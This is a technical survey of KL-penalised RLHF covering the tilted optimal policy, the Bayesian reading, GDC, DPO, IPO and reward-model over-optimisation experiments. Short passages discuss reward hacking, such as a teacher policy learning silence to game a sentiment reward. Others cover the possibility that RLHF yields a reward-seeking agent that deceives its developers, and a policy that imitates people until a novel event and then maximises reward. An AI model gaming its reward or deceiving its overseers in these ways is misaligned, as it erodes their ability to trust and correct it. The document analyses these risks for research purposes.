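| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reference model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.759 | 0.008 |
| (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), π* | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), always C | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |

In every row the last two columns add up to ln Z = 0.7675, apart from rounding. At π*, each answer's reward minus its log ratio is also the same: 0 + 0.768 for A, 1 − 0.232 for B and 2 − 1.232 for C. Moving probability from one answer to another therefore cannot increase the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

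Halving β to 0.5 changes π* to about (0.07, 0.27, 0.66), with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the reference model. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the policy that always answers C, and as β grows, π* approaches the reference model. For each point by which one response's reward exceeds another's, π* multiplies the reference model's odds of the first against the second by e^(1/β).

The formula gives the best policy but no practical way to sample from it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute Z by summing over them. Reinforcement learning does not need Z because β ln Z is the same for every policy, just as variational inference can ignore the unknown evidence.

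Near the optimum, the shortfall β KL(π‖π*) shrinks roughly with the square of the policy's error, which helps a learner that must discover the reward by trial. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the total shortfall over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T, compared with √T in earlier bounds. The result assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions and that the learner estimates the rewards of untested responses optimistically. The bound is proportional to 1/β, so it is weaker when the penalty is light.

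### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) plays the part of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Dividing the identity for J(π) by β turns it into the identity for the ELBO, the lower bound that variational inference maximises:

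| Variational inference | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Hidden variables z | Response y |
| Prior p(z) | π_ref(y) |
| Likelihood p(x\|z) | exp(r(y)/β) |
| Evidence p(x) | Z |
| Posterior p(z\|x) | π*(y) |
| Approximation q(z) | π(y) |
| ELBO | J(π)/β |

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and his co-authors call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the best output. But a full distribution also shows the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor. On the Bayesian reading, the penalty follows from having a prior, so it needs no separate justification.

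They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text. Supervised fine-tuning and a forward-KL method described below both work well by minimising a KL divergence without reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises the divergence, and that calling it reinforcement learning only describes the same process in different terms.

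The identity is exact, but it doesn't support a conclusion this strong. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy wrote varied gibberish. That objective also minimises a reverse KL to a tilted distribution, with a reference that is uniform over token strings. The target can also collapse, as π* does when β is close to zero. Minimising a divergence therefore produces good text only if the target is good, which depends on the reference model, the reward and β.

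The Bayesian reading is more useful for separating two decisions. Developers first choose a target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and then choose how to approximate it, which they call inference. A policy can fail because the target is wrong or because training did not reach it, and the two failures need different remedies.

The separation also allows methods that sample from the target without training the model. In the three-answer example, 100 samples from the reference model contain about 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs. Redrawing 100 answers from this collection, with weights of 1, 2.718 and 7.389 respectively, gives on average 28 As, 38 Bs and 34 Cs, which matches the proportions under π*.

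*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents, models that act over many steps, when the developer cannot access the model's weights. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps it drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, using a small trained network that predicts the remaining reward. In simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, it beat methods that only change the prompt. With more computation at the time of use, it also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning. With exact resampling weights and unlimited attempts, the method would sample from π*. Hwang and colleagues also describe keeping only the attempt with the highest reward, which favours reward more strongly than sampling from π* does.

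Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), took conditioning more literally and moved it into pretraining. The model learned to imitate internet text given a score for how well the text matches human preferences. This simple method gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives he tested.

### When a reward is a likelihood

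Bayes' rule requires the probability of some observation given each response. Korbak and colleagues define a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is "optimal", and set its probability given a response to exp(r(y)), taking β = 1. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so they assume that no reward is above zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing π*, but the constant is arbitrary, so only the ratios between likelihoods are meaningful. In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 makes the reference model's answers "optimal" with probability 0.29, and subtracting 3 makes it 0.11.

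Sometimes the likelihood is an actual probability. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then exactly the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

A reward learned from human comparisons can also be interpreted approximately this way. Suppose a person compares each response with a standard answer whose reward s is much higher. Under the comparison model from RLHF, response y wins with probability σ(r(y) − s), which is close to exp(r(y) − s) when the probability is small. If s = 6, answers A, B and C win 0.25, 0.67 and 1.80 per cent of the time. Conditioning the reference model's distribution over answers on a win gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), the same as π* to two decimal places.

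On this interpretation, β = 1/k corresponds to k independent wins in a row. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would correspond to 50 wins if its rewards kept the scale of the comparison model. But a reward model makes the same errors each time it scores a given response, so using its score 50 times does not provide 50 independent judgements. The human judgements used to train it are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite labeller agreement rates of 68 and 72 per cent in two of the main RLHF projects. Choosing a low β therefore means treating uncertain evidence as overwhelming, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

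Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. They also note that it does not explain the observation that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during RLHF training.

The tilted distribution explains part of the pattern. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√2 times the square root of the divergence. The ratio is also nearly constant in the three-answer example, where rewards do not follow a bell curve. The gains at β = 1 and β = 0.5 are 0.56 and 1.09, which are 1.04 and 1.06 times the square root of the divergence. However, this calculation compares the best policies for different values of β, whereas the observed pattern follows a policy during training. It remains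 unclear why training should pass close to those best policies.

A further limit is that the identity describes only the distribution of responses, not what happens inside the model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask whether RLHF produces a predictor that behaves as if conditioned on high reward, or an agent that pursues reward and might deceive its developers. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

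They describe two ways it could be false. A pretrained model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Or an agent that pursues a goal might be simpler than an accurate description of the right kind of helpful person, and training might favour the simpler solution. Two models could have the same KL divergence from π* on every training prompt and still behave differently on new ones, so the mathematics doesn't determine which hypothesis is true.

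### Reaching the target by forward KL

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) separated choosing a target distribution from approximating it before Korbak's paper did. Its method, generation with distributional control (GDC), starts from constraints instead of a reward. A constraint can apply to every text, such as "mentions Paris", or to the collection as a whole, such as "half of the biographies are about women". The target is the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among those that satisfy the constraints. RLHF uses the same divergence as its penalty.

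If every text must satisfy the constraint, the target keeps only the texts that do, in their original proportions. If the constraint applies to the collection as a whole, the target is a tilted distribution. For example, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4 per cent of the time. To reach 50 per cent, the target makes each biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. RLHF would have the same target with a reward of 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and a β of 0.396. In GDC the developer chooses the proportion, and the method calculates the tilt needed to reach it. An RLHF developer instead chooses β, which determines the proportion.

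GDC also trains the policy differently, by minimising the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which is maximum likelihood on texts from the target. Because the target can't be sampled directly, GDC samples from another model and weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under that model. The first sampler is the original model, which rarely produces a text with a word such as "amusing" (about 6 texts in 100,000), so the policy takes over as sampler whenever it has moved closer to the target than the current sampler.

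Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with reinforcement learning on 17 constraints that applied to every text. Nine required a particular word, four required any word from a list, and four required a classifier to accept the text. Reinforcement learning with only the constraint as the reward satisfied it quickly, but the text was repetitive and the policy moved far from GPT-2. When they used the target's probability as the reward on the task of writing very positive text, the policy wrote the same sentence all 10,000 times. A policy that maximises this reward always gives the most probable response, which would be B in the three-answer example, instead of reproducing the distribution.

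The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GDC, but it was less stable and its output was less varied. On the very positive task, two sentences made up about 80 per cent of its samples. The policy must have failed to reach its target, the tilted distribution, which leaves the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts unchanged. Reverse KL penalises this kind of narrowing relatively lightly.

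GDC missed its target in a different way. After 30,000 training steps, some of its texts still broke the constraints. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4 to about 36 per cent, short of the intended 50. When the constraints covered four professions at once, the share about scientists rose from 1.5 to about 20 per cent and the share about artists from about 10 to 32, against a goal of 40 for each. One would expect a forward-KL method to still produce some unwanted text.

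GDC and RLHF thus fit a policy to the same kind of target distribution but minimize the KL divergence in opposite directions. Korbak's thesis describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which also includes GDC.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed the formula. Given a policy π, they worked out the reward for which π would be the best policy. With x for the prompt, the earlier expression for the reward is

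r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The troublesome term is Z(x), the sum over all responses. But the comparison model behind RLHF, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ( β ln(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) )

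In the three-answer example with β = 1, the log ratio is 1.232 for C and −0.768 for A. The difference is 2, so people should prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time, as the original rewards imply.

Now replace π* with the policy under training and fit it by maximum likelihood. For a prompt x, a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is

−ln σ( β ln(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) )

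This is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward replaced by β times the log ratio of the policy to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference model, so it can run without sampling new text.

When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, every predicted preference is 50 per cent and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139. The predicted preference rises to 53.5 per cent and the loss falls only to 0.626. Predicting an 88 per cent preference would require a difference of 20 nats between the log ratios. A small β therefore allows large departures from the reference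 model, as it does in RLHF.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response w and lowers that of the rejected response l, with a weight of β σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The sigmoid factor is 0.12 if the policy already ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, and 0.88 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

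Using the policy as a reward model does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each group of such rewards contains exactly one that equals β ln(π/π_ref) for some policy π, if the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

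Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. For film reviews, the true reward was known because a sentiment classifier had picked the preferred texts. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It beat PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO was given the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so this result reflects how well each optimised in these runs.

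For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47 or 54 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions, so small differences in its judgements mean little. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36 per cent and PPO's was 26 per cent. For dialogue, the publicly available PPO model did no better than its base model, so DPO was instead compared with picking the best of 128 responses. DPO matched or beat that method with far less computation.

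### Where DPO and RLHF differ

The DPO loss does not average over the policy's own responses, so it does not include an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref). The KL penalty enters only through the formula for the best policy. DPO's equivalence to RLHF therefore depends on the assumptions behind that formula and on what the preference comparisons cover.

If all the comparisons in the three-answer example are between A and B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so the policy could give C a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 with the same loss. Under RLHF, the penalty would discourage a large, unrewarded rise in C's probability. DPO can recover π* only if the comparisons connect all the responses.

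The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Suppose instead that it can only multiply the probabilities of B and C by a common factor. With β = 1 and the true rewards, RLHF gives a factor of about 3.5 and a combined probability of 70 per cent for B and C. DPO's factor depends on which pairs people compare, even when their preferences are the same. If they compare only A with B, the factor is 2.7 and the combined probability is 64 per cent. If they compare only A with C, these rise to 7.4 and 83 per cent.

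*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses this problem in general. If the probability of every response can be adjusted separately, each policy corresponds in essence to a single reward, DPO's implicit reward. But a real network has a limited set of parameters, so many different rewards can lead RLHF to the same policy, and the simple formula no longer holds. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that both methods can recover the best policy when the reward model and the policy are flexible enough, but may perform differently otherwise. A modern language model is very flexible, but it shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so the assumption of full flexibility is never exactly true.

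DPO also depends on the Bradley–Terry model and can fail when preferences are unanimous. If everyone prefers C to A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so DPO drives the probability of A towards zero whatever the value of β. This can easily happen with real data, because many datasets contain only one judgement per pair. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes the result as overfitting that ignores the KL term.

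RLHF is partly protected because it trains a separate reward model, which in practice usually gives a finite gap. With a gap of 3 and β = 1, for example, the best policy answers C only about 3.3 times as often as A. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues with observing that removing the reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

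Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to another one, minus the KL penalty. DPO's ideal objective uses the log-odds of that probability instead. Raising a preference from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so IPO gives much less weight to near-certain preferences. Its loss is the squared difference between the gap in log ratios and a target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid overfitting.

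*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. With β = 2, the three-answer example has π* ≈ (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), so the best policy answers A more than twice as often as C, although people prefer C. When the condition fails, according to the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF have different objectives. However, with unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons and an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly these probabilities, so the condition is not necessary in that ideal case. If the labels were unanimous, DPO would keep raising the probability of C relative to A, and the two methods would produce different policies. The example also shows that a strong penalty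 in the shared objective can preserve the reference model's tendency to give the worse answer.

The formula for π* also requires a single β and a fixed reference model. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that one β may not suit every comparison. For each pair of responses, their method estimates how slightly higher and lower values of β would change the policy's separation of the two, and adjusts β accordingly. It outperformed DPO and most of its variants on standard chatbot tests. But when β varies from pair to pair, the policy no longer has one tilted distribution as its target, so the original derivation no longer applies.

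As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, DPO's main drawback is that it can learn only from preference data. Reinforcement learning can use any reward, including one from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

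## Does the penalty stop over-optimisation of the reward model? Evidence from 2020 to 2026

The RLHF penalty is meant to keep a policy among responses that its reward model can score reliably. To test whether it does, researchers let policies move further and further from the reference model and check whether the responses keep improving.

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with an early version of their reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies with different values of β, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Small departures from the SFT model improved the summaries. With weaker penalties and larger KL divergences, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The policy furthest from the SFT model had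 a KL divergence of about 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token for summaries of under 48 tokens.

The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier under ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

### The square root of KL

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training, the pattern that Korbak and colleagues could not explain. A small change to a policy shifts the average reward in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the change. Bai and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy stayed close to its starting point for most of their training. They also guess that the straight line of reward against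 √KL might be an upper limit on the reward at each KL.

Such a limit does exist if rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The penalised reward of any policy is at most β ln Z, which for a bell curve equals the reference model's average reward plus s²/(2β). A policy with KL divergence K therefore gains at most βK + s²/(2β) over the reference model. This is true for every positive β, and β = s/√(2K) gives the tightest limit:

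gain in average reward ≤ s√(2K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use an equivalent argument in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. A policy 2 nats from the reference model can gain at most two standard deviations, and a policy 8 nats away can gain at most four. The tilted distribution reaches this limit exactly. But a policy can reach it on the reward model's score without gaining anything in true quality.

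### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and it needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure also defines a policy, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on its KL divergence from the reference model.

Line up all possible responses in order of score along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability under the reference model. Drawing a response is then the same as drawing a point u uniformly from the interval. Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such points, which has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions of u is

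average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n. For n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91.

The point u determines the response, and processing data cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the response distributions is at most this large. The bound is nearly exact when every response is very improbable, as with long texts, but it can be loose otherwise. If the reference model has only two responses, each with probability one half, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and its KL divergence from the reference model is just under ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

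Best-of-n raises the average score nearly as much as any policy could at the same KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. No policy with that divergence could average more than 1.92 standard deviations above the mean.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality at many levels of KL takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher score. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised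 policies against the proxies. The gold score was easy to compute, so they could track it throughout optimisation.

The proxy score kept rising as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

gold score (best-of-n) = d(a − b d)

gold score (reinforcement learning) = d(a − b ln d)

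The starting policy scores zero, and the positive numbers a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148.

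Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, well. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less certain near zero divergence, where its slope approaches infinity.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score fell off more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL.

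Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Each of its updates starts from the latest policy, and some changes unrelated to the reward still add to the divergence. A KL of 10 nats can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

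Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in proxy score from selection is then a gain in gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving answers.

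### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs set β to zero. In one further series, Gao and colleagues varied β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger β raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold score at that KL. The penalised runs followed the same gold curve as the others and settled at a lower KL, as if training had been stopped sooner.

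The first half of this result fits the mathematics of the tilted distribution. Among all policies within a given KL of the reference model, a tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward, so the penalty should raise the proxy score at each KL. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the gold score will rise too. A higher proxy score with the same gold score means the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors more.

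Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, even when β is zero. They do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between human judgements and what people really want.

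If the result holds more widely, the penalty can prevent over-optimisation only by keeping the policy short of the peak, and developers must find the peak some other way. They could locate it by collecting new judgements of the policy's own responses, and retraining the proxy on those judgements can also move it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training the proxy on new data at each of k stages, including the first, would add b d ln k to the final gold score.

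### The same curve without a reward model

DPO and its relatives train directly on comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless found the same rise and fall (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The SLiC loss gives no further incentive to separate two responses once their implicit rewards differ by 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

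For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. With small values of β, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL did about as well as the formula, so the fit is not evidence for the logarithmic term in particular.

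DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an earlier explanation in terms of forward KL. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over those responses is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Performance again rose and then fell as the square root of this forward KL increased, so the improvement came with some loss of probability for the preferred responses.

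### How much data supports how much KL

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, arguing that the attainable gain in true reward grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence.

Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The average gain is at most s√(2K), as before, but the data also limit it. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no reason to prefer any response outside that set. If a fraction p of all responses suits a particular prompt, the policy is in effect choosing among about 2pM candidates, and its average gain is at most s√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more KL adds little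 or nothing to the gain.

The proof allows the average true reward to plateau but not to decline. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the average proxy score raises the average true reward by the same amount. The declines in earlier experiments must have another cause, such as a reward model that extrapolates badly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A line in ln M accounted for 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than √ln M when the labels were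 noisy. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured √ln M. Reweighting samples to approximate the tilted distribution gave similar results.

If the gain is proportional to √ln M, 500 times as much data increases it by only 40 per cent. However, the experiment is narrower in scope than the formula. Aouad and colleagues increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so they did not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. They used no human labels and trained no policies. Their largest n, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning often reaches much higher values.

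### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can fail in principle, not just in particular experiments, even when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is tiny. They write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how often very large errors occur on outputs sampled from the reference model.

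A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Choose a large t and build a policy that produces responses with errors above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise follows the reference model. The errors above t alone add at least t × 10/t = 10 points to the average score. For comparison, the last column gives the KL divergence of the same construction when the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), which is light-tailed:

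| t | Policy's probability of an error above t | KL with tail 1/t³, nats | KL with tail e^(−t), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain stays above 10, and the same construction works for any other gain. The policy is almost identical to the reference model, apart from a very rare response with an enormous score. If true quality is light-tailed, its average cannot rise much at such a small KL. Kwa and colleagues call a huge score with no real improvement catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target.

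When the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, no value of β prevents over-optimisation. The average of exp(r/β) under that model is infinite for every β, so the normalising constant Z is infinite and training has no tilted distribution to approach.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think actual training would more likely increase both the score and the KL, and quality might then rise too. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

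Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts from a chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were heavy-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary texts, but the chat model gave it a probability of about e^(−1340). Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average score and require a large KL divergence of 13 nats.

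The evidence so far suggests that these reward models have light tails. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and other reward models may differ. Capping the reward rules out the problem, but it can distort a reward whose true values are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

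Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make quality fall, so light tails alone do not explain the curves of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model makes errors only on middling responses, whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and these errors have standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all extremely high scores come from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise the average quality above about 1.

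### A reference model that is itself a guess

Developers who penalise departures from a reference model usually trust the model less than the people whose text it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail because the model and the people differ. Imitation learning minimises KL(people‖reference), but if the reference model takes a harmful action 1 per cent of the time and people never take it, this adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence. A policy identical to the reference model then has a penalty of zero, even though KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

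Their main theorem concerns an idealised reference model, a Bayesian predictor that assigns prior weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, with more weight on patterns that have shorter descriptions. One such pattern is to imitate the trusted people until some new event occurs and then maximise reward. Before the event, this pattern makes the same predictions as imitation alone, so earlier data cannot lower its weight relative to imitation. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the pattern keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of imitation alone. A policy that follows the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most about Δ ln 2 nats. With Δ = 30, this limit is about 21 nats in total, however long the policy runs.

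More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly. The danger also arises only if the policy can find a near-optimal strategy and the reward's near-optimal strategies are harmful. No real language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF.

To test part of the argument in practice, they set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model for the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and its policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of up to 256 tokens. The policy learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a middling reward. After a few silent exchanges, the reference model also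 predicted more silence. The policy therefore used most of its budget in the first few turns and could then stay silent with little further KL divergence.

GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat policy's 89 per cent of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly answer with silence even that often, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model, which imitates it. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. They conclude that developers should monitor the total KL.

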